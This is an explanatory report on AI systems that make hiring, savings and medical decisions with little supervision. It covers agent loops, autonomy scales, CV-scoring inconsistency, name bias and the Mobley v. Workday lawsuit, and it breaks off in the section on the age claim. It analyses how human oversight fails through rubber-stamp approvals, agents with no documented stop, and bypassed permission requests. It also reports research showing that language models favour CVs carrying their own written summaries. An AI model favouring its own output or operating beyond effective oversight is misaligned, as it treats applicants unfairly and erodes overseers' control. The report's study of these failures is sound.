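# AI systems that decide with little human supervision in hiring, savings and medicine

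## What it means to give an AI system a goal and leave it the means

In a delegated decision, a person sets the goal and a machine chooses the means or the outcome. Employers now delegate parts of hiring to AI systems, savers delegate transfers and investments, and health services delegate some diagnoses and prescriptions. These systems differ widely in what they may do without being asked. Supervision ranges from a person approving every decision to nobody checking until a customer complains.

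A recruiter with 900 applications for a warehouse manager's job asks an AI system to find twenty people worth interviewing. A saver asks for help putting aside $6,000 by next December without the checking account ever dropping below $300. A patient whose blood pressure tablets run out on Friday asks for a refill.

The simplest software follows a fixed rule, with all the choices made by people in advance. It might reject every applicant without a forklift license, move $500 into savings on the first of each month, or renew a prescription if the doctor's original order has refills left.

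Other software makes recommendations, such as ranking applicants, suggesting saving $140 this week, or drafting a refill for a doctor to sign. A person still decides, at least formally. But the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) points out that a recruiter who approves a machine-made shortlist is choosing from options the system has already filtered and ordered. If she reads only the top twenty applications, the other 880 applicants are rejected because of a ranking that nobody checked.

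A system that decides within limits set by people goes a step further and chooses what to do within them. In savings, it works out each week's transfer, up to $200, and makes it. In hiring, it sends the rejection emails. In medicine, it renews any drug on an approved list unless the patient's answers raise a warning.

An open goal sets only loose limits on what an AI system may do. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, and observes that vague instructions give an AI agent more discretion over how to do it. A system given an instruction as vague as "get me to $6,000" might look for a better account, cancel a subscription or sell some shares.

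### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that is given a goal, chooses the steps towards it and carries them out with software tools. A tool can be a web search, a database query, an email account or a payment service.

The core of an agent is a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software puts the user's request into a prompt, along with instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and one user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

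Suppose the recruiter gives such an agent the goal of finding twenty people worth interviewing. The model might first plan to read the job description, search the applications, compare the best ones and send invitations. Its first tool call searches the applicant database for "warehouse manager" and returns 41 names. Nobody specified the next step in advance. The model may widen the search to include people who ran a stockroom under another job title, or it may start comparing the 41 applicants it found. This choice affects who has a chance at the job, but the recruiter won't see it unless she reads the log. The loop ends when the model returns "I have invited twenty candidates", even if other applicants were better suited to the job.

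### Systems that decide but do not plan

A scoring model, by contrast, takes in a CV and returns a number. A diagnostic classifier takes in a photograph of the back of the eye and returns a category, such as "refer to a specialist" or "no disease found". Neither makes a plan, chooses tools or takes further steps. People set the threshold and decided what happens after each result.

A system that cannot choose its means still decides, in the sense that matters to an applicant or patient, if the letter goes out without anyone reading the case. Many deployed systems called "autonomous" are of this kind. The word "agent" is no more reliable. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, has seen companies use "AI agent" for chatbots with no external tools.

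*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes autonomy from agency. Autonomy is how far developers designed a system to run without its user's involvement. Agency is the system's capacity to act intentionally, which is lower if it has few tools. A program that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has high autonomy and low agency. So does an eye classifier that reports straight to the patient.

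*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included a system only if it could work with minimal oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own towards a high-level task, change things in its environment, handle under-specified instructions, and adapt to new tasks. The eye classifier meets only the first of these criteria.

Even real agents often have little freedom to choose their means. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had built agents for real users, and 16 of them had fixed the sequence of tasks beforehand. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It makes its own decisions only within each step. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.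 The data end in November 2025 and over-represent the researchers' own professional networks, so they are a poor guide to how much freedom agents have today.

### Forms of supervision

Under prior approval, a person must agree before the system's decision takes effect. For example, a refill goes to the pharmacy only after the doctor signs it. This can stop a mistake before it harms anyone, but it takes somebody's time on every case.

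Review after the fact means that a person checks all decisions, or a sample of them, once they have taken effect. It suits a transfer between a saver's own accounts, which she can undo the next morning, much better than it suits a prescription. Sampling also weakens the protection for any one person. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a week, ten of them bad, and a reviewer reads 50 at random. Even a reviewer who would recognize every bad decision has about a 60% chance of seeing none of them that week (roughly 0.95 to the tenth power). Over several months the reviewer will learn from the samples that about one decision in a hundred is wrong, but that will do little for a patient who got the wrong tablets in the first week.

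Escalation means that the system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. This lets reviewers concentrate on hard cases, but only if the system identifies them, and a mistake made with high confidence gets no review. For that reason, some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed combine escalation with sampling. A second model scores the confidence of each answer, and experts check all the low-confidence answers and a random share of the high-confidence ones.

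Control over an agent also includes the power to stop it, although stopping it does not undo what it has already done. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their catalog. Four others run on their own with no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only options are to halt every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, which a manager will hesitate to do over one odd email.

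People mix these forms of oversight. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) set constraints in advance, followed the agent's work as it happened or reviewed the result, depending on the risk, their trust in the tool and how rushed they were. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats oversight as a set of tools that operators choose from according to the length and stakes of the task. The tools include reviewing a plan before the agent starts and flagging irreversible actions.

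Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. One reason is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its stated autonomy. The paper proposes measuring how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice wrong proposals that testers have planted. If human review fails, it can leave an oversight gap, a point at which a harmful decision can take effect with nobody able, informed or obliged to stop or correct it.

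### A scale of autonomy, and how much of it people grant

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the habit back to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and for AI agents it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues. Each level takes its name from the role left to the user. Feng and colleagues illustrate them with a research report; applied to the recruiter's shortlist, they look like this:

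| Level | User's role | What the user does | The recruiter's shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | Reads the applications and asks for a summary of one |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | Splits the pile with the agent and corrects its notes |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads | Tells the agent that night-shift experience counts for more than a degree |
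| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | Clicks "approve" before the invitations go out |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | Finds in the log that twenty people have an invitation |

The central claim behind the scale is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a mediocre one run freely on a narrow task. A company therefore cannot excuse a missing approval step by pointing to how good the technology has become. Feng and colleagues are less confident about level 4, where bored users may approve whatever appears. They note that if a level 4 agent needs only one easy click to produce a risky result, it is about as risky as a level 5 agent.

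The scale measures how involved the user is, meaning whoever issues the request, so it misses things that matter in hiring and medicine. The job applicant is not the user at any level. In the refill case, the user may be the patient, who can approve every step without knowing whether two drugs interact.

Published accounts also differ on whether any agents have reached the top of the autonomy range. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but one of the scales it compares reserves "full autonomy" for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight. Staufer and colleagues use the Feng scale, which measures only how involved the user is, and place several products at level 5. Chat assistants are mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. On business platforms, a person configures the agent at level 1 or 2, but once deployed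 it often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by a new email or a changed database entry with no one involved. These ratings are based on public documents up to the end of 2025, without experimental tests of the products, and their catalog leaves out agents built for a single field.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed figures on how much freedom users give AI agents, though the company sells such agents itself. The paper covers millions of interactions, many of them with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent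 and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

The same study examined almost a million individual tool calls by Anthropic customers' software. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where running the program exposes many mistakes. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in medicine or finance may take far more effort.

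According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with those requests bypassed. But users reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. The high approval rate is partly to be expected, since most single commands are harmless, but people seem to push back more when they can see where the work is heading. On most individual and team subscriptions, the default is now an automated check instead of the user's approval of each action.

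### Measuring the errors of a classifier

Sensitivity and specificity describe the errors of a system that classifies people as ill or healthy. Sensitivity is the share of ill people it classifies as ill, and specificity is the share of healthy people it classifies as healthy.

Suppose 1,000 people are tested for an eye disease and 100 of them have it. The test flags 90 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 90%. It clears 720 of the 900 healthy people, so its specificity is 80%, and the other 180 get a false alarm. In all, it flags 270 people, one in three of whom has the disease, and clears 730, ten of whom have it.

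A doctor who examines everyone the test flags will catch the 180 false alarms, but she will not see the ten patients it missed, because the system sent them home. Lowering the threshold for a referral would find more of the missed patients but also produce more false alarms.

The share of flagged people who have the disease also depends on how common it is among those tested. If 1,000 people take the same test and only ten are ill, it flags nine of the ten, along with 198 healthy people. Only one in 23 of those flagged has the disease, though the test's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

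In hiring, an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job, so nobody can say how many good candidates it has turned down because of a low CV score.

### Five questions for any delegated decision

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegating a task also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the issue of accountability. It distinguishes tasks by, among other things, how easily someone can verify the result and how far anyone can undo it. Applying this account to hiring, savings and medicine leads to five questions.

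1. Who set the goal? The recruiter asked for people worth interviewing. If the vendor trained its score on past hires, the score measures resemblance to past hires, and the vendor has set part of the goal without the recruiter noticing.

2. Which means are open to the system? The answer lies in its tools, spending limits and permissions, and these can be wider than anyone intended. In Codex, Bolin explains, the sandbox that confines the agent's own commands does not cover tools that users connect from elsewhere. Those have to enforce their own limits.

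3. What does someone check before the decision takes effect? A doctor who sees the patient's full record and a doctor who sees a green button are both giving prior approval.

4. Who can reverse it? Tomašev and colleagues count a financial trade and an email to an outsider as irreversible, and a drafted email as reversible. A rejected applicant can ask for a second look only if she knows that a machine turned her down and the job is still open. A patient cannot return a tablet she has swallowed.

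5. Who answers for harm? A human professional knows that a bad decision may cost her a license or a job, and acts accordingly. For an AI system, as *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) puts it, the response to a failure happens around the system. The consequences land on the vendor, the employer, the clinic or the person harmed. Which of them is often hard to tell, because an agent on a business platform is a joint product: the customer cannot inspect the underlying model, and the platform cannot foresee every use the customer will find for it.

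## Recruitment agents and CV scores: what they do and how consistent they are

Hiring Assistant, LinkedIn's AI agent for recruiters, went on general sale in September 2025 after a pilot of about a year, according to ERE Weekly. A recruiter describes a vacancy, and the agent searches LinkedIn's profiles for suitable people, assesses them and writes to them. Simpler products only score the CVs that people send in. Both kinds of software reduce the pool of candidates before a recruiter reads anything, so it matters whether they would assess the same candidate the same way twice.

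### One vacancy in Hiring Assistant

ZenML's *Building an Enterprise-Grade AI Agent for Recruiting at Scale* (2025) summarizes an account of LinkedIn's recruiting agent that the company's engineers published in October 2025. A recruiter could, for example, use the agent to look for a warehouse manager.

A recruiter types a brief into a chat. The agent confirms the title, location and seniority, infers missing details, and drafts a list of qualifications, partly from the company's past hiring projects. The recruiter reviews the list before the agent assesses anyone. If earlier managers all had logistics degrees, the list may include a degree. If it does and the recruiter leaves it in, a warehouse supervisor with fifteen years' experience but no degree starts at a disadvantage. According to ERE Weekly, the recruiter can also name a "perfect" candidate and get similar profiles. This favors people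 whose careers followed the same route.

The agent then turns the list into several search queries, runs them and revises them based on the results. Candidates who match no query are excluded before the software assesses them. Some meaning is lost when the list is turned into queries. For example, "NY" can mean the city, the metropolitan area or the state. LinkedIn's engineers gave that example in a talk summarized in ZenML's *Building LinkedIn's First Production Agent*, and pointed out that two stages that are each 90% accurate are only 81% accurate together. Five such stages would be 59% accurate.

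Recruitment agents can return very different candidates for the same request. *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026) compared two agents on one request. A general web agent returned five people and a specialized one returned 46, with no name in common. In a wider test, even the specialized agent, which is the paper's own product, found only 24% of the relevant people that all the systems found in total.

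Next, a language model that LinkedIn trained to rank candidates compares each profile with the qualifications and makes a recommendation, with reasons and evidence. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025), a paper by LinkedIn engineers, describes a tool for suggesting candidates that also estimates how likely a person is to answer a recruiter's message. A good warehouse manager who ignores LinkedIn messages may therefore rank below a weaker one who replies.

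The agent can send the first message and the follow-ups, answer questions about the job and book a phone call. Someone the agent doesn't message never learns that the job existed, so she can't complain about being passed over.

Finally, the recruiter chooses from the people the agent recommends. "We are not making the Hiring Assistant make autonomous choices," LinkedIn's Prashanthi Padmanabhan said in Computer Weekly's *LinkedIn touts agentic AI to slash recruitment time*. That is a fair description of the last step, but the recruiter judges only the profiles they open. LinkedIn's early users reviewed 62% fewer profiles, according to company figures in HR Brew's *LinkedIn's first agent, Hiring Assistant, expands availability globally after first year* (2025). By May 2026 LinkedIn was advertising 81% fewer, according to HR Tech Feed's *LinkedIn announces new model enhancements for Hiring Assistant*.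 At those rates, a recruiter who once opened 100 profiles would now open 38 or 19. This saves time, as LinkedIn says, but it also means that more people depend on the ranking alone.

The agent also learns from the recruiter's clicks and messages. It needs her approval before it changes the qualifications, but she can only click on people it has shown her, so good candidates it never shows her don't affect what it learns.

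### How a CV becomes a number

Ordinary software puts the CV, the job description and some instructions into a prompt, and a language model writes a number as the score. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) simulated a hiring manager with a prompt that instructed the model to rate competence, agency and fit in whole numbers from 1 to 10, without commentary.

The model computes a probability for each continuation of the text, and the software picks one. If "7" has a probability of 55% and "6" has 40%, the same CV will get a 7 on some runs and a 6 on others. Developers can make the software always pick the most likely continuation, but the scores may still vary. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, used that setting and scored each CV 20 times to allow for this variation.

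The researchers ran 16,800 evaluations, testing four publicly downloadable models with 210 synthetic CVs for 14 jobs. Scores out of 100 reflected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, the average score given by one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5. But when the same model had to choose between "shortlist" and "reject", it shortlisted both versions every time.

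The same CV score can mean different things on different models. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If a vendor swaps one model for the other and the employer keeps a cut-off of 65, the swap changes who gets through, probably without the employer knowing.

Comparing CVs side by side avoids the problem of scale, but the order of the CVs then affects the choice. All four models picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often, and when the stronger CV came first, the model usually picked the weaker one.

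Employers turn scores into decisions in two main ways. They can set a cut-off, and the software moves everyone below it into a "reject" folder. Or they can have the software rank the candidates, and the recruiter reads down the list until she has enough people to interview, which in effect rejects everyone further down. Some employers who set a cut-off also cap the score of anyone who lacks an essential requirement. *Mira-Embeddings-V1* (2026) used this method, with a pass mark of 75, when testing search models for recruitment.

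### Identical CVs on two platforms

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, investigates two commercial products, Manatal and Talenteria. The London-based privacy campaign group tested free trials of both in January and February. The testers created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and two members of staff applied to them with their real CVs, submitting one identical application per listing (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026).

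Talenteria gave the same legal officer's CV scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of ten, and the same technologist's CV scores from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologist applications 28%, but it gave a different CV for the same job 55% on one submission and 78% on another.

The testers then set Talenteria to reject any score below 6 and send scores from 6 to 9 to interview, so differences of this size could decide whether an applicant was rejected or interviewed. The filter was also inconsistent, rejecting two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

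Each tester also submitted a CV that ChatGPT had written from the job listing and a list of previous jobs. These CVs named no employers or universities, and one contained the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". Both platforms still tended to score them higher than the human CVs. Privacy International highlights a gap of 3.67 points on Talenteria, but that compares the highest score for a ChatGPT CV with the lowest for a human CV, so the typical gap was smaller.

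Manatal and Talenteria both showed written reasons for a score, such as a lack of project management experience, but not how those reasons affected it. When the testers added a language requirement on Manatal, a candidate's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no languages. Manatal may have treated a CV written in English as evidence that the candidate knew English, but a recruiter could not have found out. Both products displayed the score by default, and neither let recruiters change it, though Talenteria let them move the candidate to another folder.

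Manatal did not reply to Privacy International. Talenteria (2026) replied that its product supports recruiters and should not be the sole basis for a rejection, and that employers remain responsible for their decisions. The lawsuit Mobley v. Workday has tested that division of responsibility. Talenteria had since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 models to GPT-5, based its scoring criteria more closely on the job description, and let recruiters override scores. The company acknowledged some variability and observed that qualified people also judge the same CV differently. It denied any intentional preference for the ChatGPT CVs but accepted that a CV tailored to the listing may score higher because it contains more matching terms.

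The comparison with human recruiters is reasonable, but Privacy International did not test any. Its test, with two people applying for two jobs, was too small to show how often such products go wrong, and the current version of Talenteria may be more consistent. However, the applications were identical, so differences between candidates cannot explain the spread in scores. Talenteria also releases a new version about once a month, so two people who apply for the same job a few weeks apart may be scored differently.

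### How many places depend on chance

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the 50 with the highest scores go on the shortlist. If the software scored each CV many times, each applicant would have a stable average. Assume these averages form a bell curve around 60 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and that a single run adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3. Two runs on the same CV then differ by a little over three points on average.

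If the recruiter had the whole pile of CVs scored twice, only 33 or 34 of the 50 names would appear on both shortlists. The cut-off falls at about 77 points, where there are nine or ten applicants to every point, so a small scoring error moves many people on or off the shortlist.

About 14 applicants have average scores above 82 and are almost certain of a place. Around 100 have average scores between 72 and 82 and compete for about 35 places. Their chance of getting one rises from about 4% at a score of 72 to about 95% at 82. A single run gives about 12 of the 50 places to people who would miss out if the software averaged many runs.

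If the error were 1 point instead of 3, about six places would go to different applicants from one run to the next, and if it were 5 points, half the places would. Talenteria's ten scores for the legal officer, converted to a 100-point scale, suggest an error of 5 or 6 points. But ten scores give only a rough estimate, and nobody knows how widely scores would spread in a real pool of applicants.

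Employers could cheaply remove much of this inconsistency by scoring each CV nine times and taking the average, which would cut a random error of 3 points to 1. Averaging would not correct a mistake that the software repeats on every run.

A wrong score can do more damage if it is perfectly stable, because the applicant can't escape it by trying another employer that uses the same score. Fortune (2026) reports on an audit of Pymetrics, a company whose assessments use games instead of CVs and whose scores employers can reuse for up to 330 days. Among people who applied for ten jobs that Pymetrics screened, 4% got ten rejections, more than chance would produce if each employer decided independently. Part of that excess is to be expected, since separate human recruiters would also often agree about a weak applicant.

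### Preference for text by the same model

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested for a possible repeated error, in which a model favours its own writing. They took 2,245 real CVs written by people before chatbots became common, removed the opening summary from each, and had language models write new ones from the rest of the CV. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one.

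After the researchers controlled for length, tone and other features of the writing, the larger models still favored their own summaries over human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the 82-point gap means choosing its own version about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Polished writing does not seem to explain this preference. In a smaller comparison, three models consistently chose their own summaries even when human judges thought the human version was better.

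In simulated hiring across 24 occupations, a model shortlisted four of ten applicants for interview. Five applicants had human-written CVs, and five had CVs with summaries written by the model itself. Applicants with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting.

The models in this experiment received no job description, so matching terms cannot explain their preference. Matching terms could explain the result in Privacy International's test, because ChatGPT received the job listing. A commercial screener may well reward both matching terms and a familiar style.

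Xu and colleagues' main test was narrow, though, because the models judged short summaries without the rest of the CV. Those models are also all old now. Their preference for their own summaries became weak or inconsistent when both summaries came from language models, and GPT-4o rated DeepSeek-V3's summaries above its own. For an applicant, using any chatbot probably matters more than using the same one as the employer.

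Two simple remedies reduced this self-preference. Instructing the model to ignore who wrote the text lowered it from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 for Llama 3.3. Having two small models with little self-preference vote alongside the main one lowered it to 30 and 23 points, respectively. Small models may assess CVs poorly in other respects, so an employer would need to check what else the vote changes.

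### Bias by name

Studies disagree on whether language models discriminate by the name on a CV. Roy and colleagues review several that found discrimination, including a large 2025 experiment by An and colleagues in which the models scored women's names higher and Black men's names lower when qualifications were comparable. According to a guide by the recruitment company Jack & Jill (2026), that experiment used 361,000 CVs and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3. The guide also describes tests on more than 500 job listings in which language models favored white-associated names 85% of the time.

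By contrast, Roy and colleagues' own test found no significant overall difference in scores when they put 80 Indian names on each CV, some with surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and some without. But individual gaps could be large. On one CV with two qualifications removed, "Pooja Nadar" scored 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78, though both had scored 85 on the full version. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction.

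The researchers chose these pairs after seeing the results, and with so many names, some large gaps would appear by chance. The lack of an overall pattern suggests instability more than prejudice. An audit of group averages can therefore pass a system that treats individual applicants, such as Pooja Nadar, erratically.

Newer models may be less biased than those in the earlier studies, but the studies also used different names, countries and methods, so they do not prove an improvement. Method alone can change the results considerably. Roy and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions in which ties and the order of options affected results about as much as demographic differences did.

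Field experiments in the United States and India have shown that human recruiters also discriminate by name. Having a person review the software's recommendations may not correct its bias, because biased recommendations influence the reviewer's choices.

### How many employers use these systems

Privacy International cites an estimate that 90% of employers use some automated system to prioritize, rank or reject applicants. This category is very broad and would include a filter that checks for a forklift license. Onrec's *AI agents are entering recruitment. Where should human judgement begin?* (2026) reports on LinkedIn's January 2026 survey of 6,554 HR professionals in several countries, in which 93% of recruiters planned to use more AI that year. LinkedIn sells such tools, and the figure measures plans, not actual use. LinkedIn counted more than 500 customer companies and 8,000 users for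 its Hiring Assistant in the year before general release.

These figures don't show how likely an applicant is to be rejected without anyone considering her application. Employers rarely disclose how their screening works, as SocialTalent's *AI Didn't Invent Ageism in Hiring, It Just Made It Faster* points out, so there is no reliable count of such rejections. Even an employer's own answer may overstate human review, since a recruiter who reads only the top of a ranked list can honestly say that people review applications.

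*Recruitment rewired*, a 2026 report by the ICO, the British regulator, is based on information employers volunteered, not on an audit. The ICO concluded that automated hiring decisions need more safeguards than employers appeared to have. It also said that employers who rely on meaningful human involvement must apply it to every candidate at a given stage.

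## Mobley v. Workday: who answers for an automated rejection

Mobley v. Workday, a lawsuit in the federal court in San Francisco, tests whether a company that sells hiring software can be liable when an employer using that software turns someone down. Some of Workday's features compare applicants with a job's requirements and pass the result to the recruiter. The applicants suing Workday say these features discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the decisions. Since 2023 the court has ruled on who may sue, under which laws and on what legal theory, but it has made no finding that the software discriminates.

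### A rejection at 1:50 a.m.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. The fullest account of his complaint is in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), an order by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on whether the case could go ahead. Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday and has been rejected every time.

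Mobley usually found a job on a site such as LinkedIn, clicked through to the employer's Workday page and uploaded a CV showing his college and his graduation year, 1995. Some employers also had him take a personality test. One night he applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50. Hewlett Packard Enterprise turned him down for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

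The hour of Unum's email makes it likely that nobody read Mobley's application. It doesn't show what kind of software rejected him, because a fixed rule about a missing qualification works as fast as an AI score. Hewlett Packard rejected him the month after he applied, which left plenty of time for a person to decide.

Mobley sued in February 2023. The court dismissed his first complaint but let him rewrite it. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination, filed a brief supporting him (Seyfarth, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). On July 12, 2024, Lin allowed the main part of the new complaint to proceed. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and considers only whether they state a plausible claim, so the order's description of Workday's software comes largely from Mobley.

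Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, because Mobley had alleged at most that the company knew of the effects. She also ruled that Workday was not an employment agency. Under the law, an employment agency finds workers for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. A product like LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, which searches for candidates, seems closer to that definition, though the issue did not arise in this case.

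### The agency argument and Workday's reply

The claim that survived was that Workday had acted as its customers' agent. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf. This has nothing to do with AI agents, and a vendor could become a legal agent by supplying a simple scoring tool. The argument has five premises:

1. The federal laws against discrimination in hiring apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of one.
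2. An outside company is an agent in this sense if an employer has handed it work that employers traditionally do themselves.
3. Deciding who gets an interview and who gets a rejection is work of that kind.
4. Workday's customers handed part of this work to its software, which recommends some applicants and rejects others.
5. It makes no difference that software does the work instead of a person.

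If all five hold, Workday is liable for its own part in any unlawful discrimination.

At the hearing, Workday disputed the first premise, arguing that "any agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. It cited a 1993 appeals ruling that individual supervisors are not personally liable. Lin held that Workday had raised this argument too late and also rejected it on the merits. The 1993 court had exempted supervisors because they have limited resources and because their employer, which is already liable, can control them, and neither reason applies to a large software company.

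Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who went to a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable in such a case.

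Lin based the fifth premise on an older pension case. An appeals court had held an outside administrator liable as the employer's agent for calculating retirement benefits from mortality tables that gave men more than women. The court considered which job the employer had handed over and ignored how the administrator did it. Lin reasoned that if software were exempt, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

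The fourth premise is the most open to challenge, because it depends on facts that nobody has yet proved. Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company is not an agent, because its product plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, takes this as a warning to employers that the vendor may answer for what its own AI does, but they must answer for the criteria they set. In practice the two overlap, because the employer writes the job posting and switches the feature on, and the vendor's model determines which CVs count as a good match.

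Workday answers the fourth premise by arguing that its customers control everything that matters. In 2025 it told the court that it does not recommend, screen out or assess applicants. In her order on the age claim, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with the company's own description of a feature called Candidate Skills Match. The feature extracts skills from the job posting and the CV, then reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin wrote that even if the feature cannot reject anyone by itself, an applicant with a "low" score could count as someone Workday did not recommend.

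By November 2026, Workday was calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also argued that a court would have to decide job by job whether it had acted as an employer's agent, because recruiters and hiring managers at each employer choose whom to reject.

That argument has some merit. Two recruiters may use the same software with the same settings, but one who opens every application and ignores the labels has delegated very little, while one who opens only the "strong" applications has delegated most of the screening. Lin concluded in 2025 that these differences need not split up the case at that stage. If the ratings are biased against older people, every older applicant is at a disadvantage, however much weight a recruiter gives the ratings.

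### How a court would measure disparate impact

With the intent claims gone, the case depends on disparate impact, where a rule or tool rejects a protected group at a markedly higher rate, even if no one intended it to. Mobley must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to one company, 600 of them under 40 and 400 aged 40 or over. The software advances 120 of the younger applicants (20%) and 48 of the older ones (12%), so the older group's selection rate is 60% of the younger group's. A long-standing rule of thumb among US regulators, written for race and sex, treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. At equal rates, about 67 older applicants would have advanced, and chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about once in a thousand times. If only 50 people had applied, the same difference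 in rates could easily be due to chance.

Even if the gap is well established, the defendant can still argue that the practice measures something the job requires, in a race or sex case, or that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, in an age case.

Combining results from many employers can also create a gap between age groups even when no employer treats them differently. Say one company advances 30% of its applicants and another advances 10%, regardless of age. If 400 younger people apply to the first company and 200 to the second, 140 of the 600 advance, or 23%. If 100 older people apply to the first and 300 to the second, 60 of the 400 advance, or 15%. The older group's rate is again less than two-thirds of the younger group's, but only because of where people applied. A statistician can correct for this by comparing applicants for the same job, but only with data on each job.

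Mobley's own record of rejections helped him in 2024. Lin compared it to one employer rejecting more than 100 qualified applicants like him, and considered it more telling because the rejections came from many employers in different industries. The record is harder to interpret as statistical evidence. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, count more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers on the platform in 2024. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance, only about one person in 2,700 would get no offers from 100 applications. But if the chance were 2%, as it may be for popular jobs advertised online, 13% would get none. People with long runs of rejections are also the most likely to sue.

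Political backing for disparate impact has weakened since the EEOC supported Mobley. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that a federal memo of June 2026 called disparate-impact enforcement contrary to Title VII, the main law against job discrimination by race and sex. Mobley's suit is private, so a change in government enforcement does not end it.

### The age claim and its 15,000 members

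On May 16, 2025, Lin let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, in which people take part only if they sign up. The proposed group was everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and had not received an employment recommendation.

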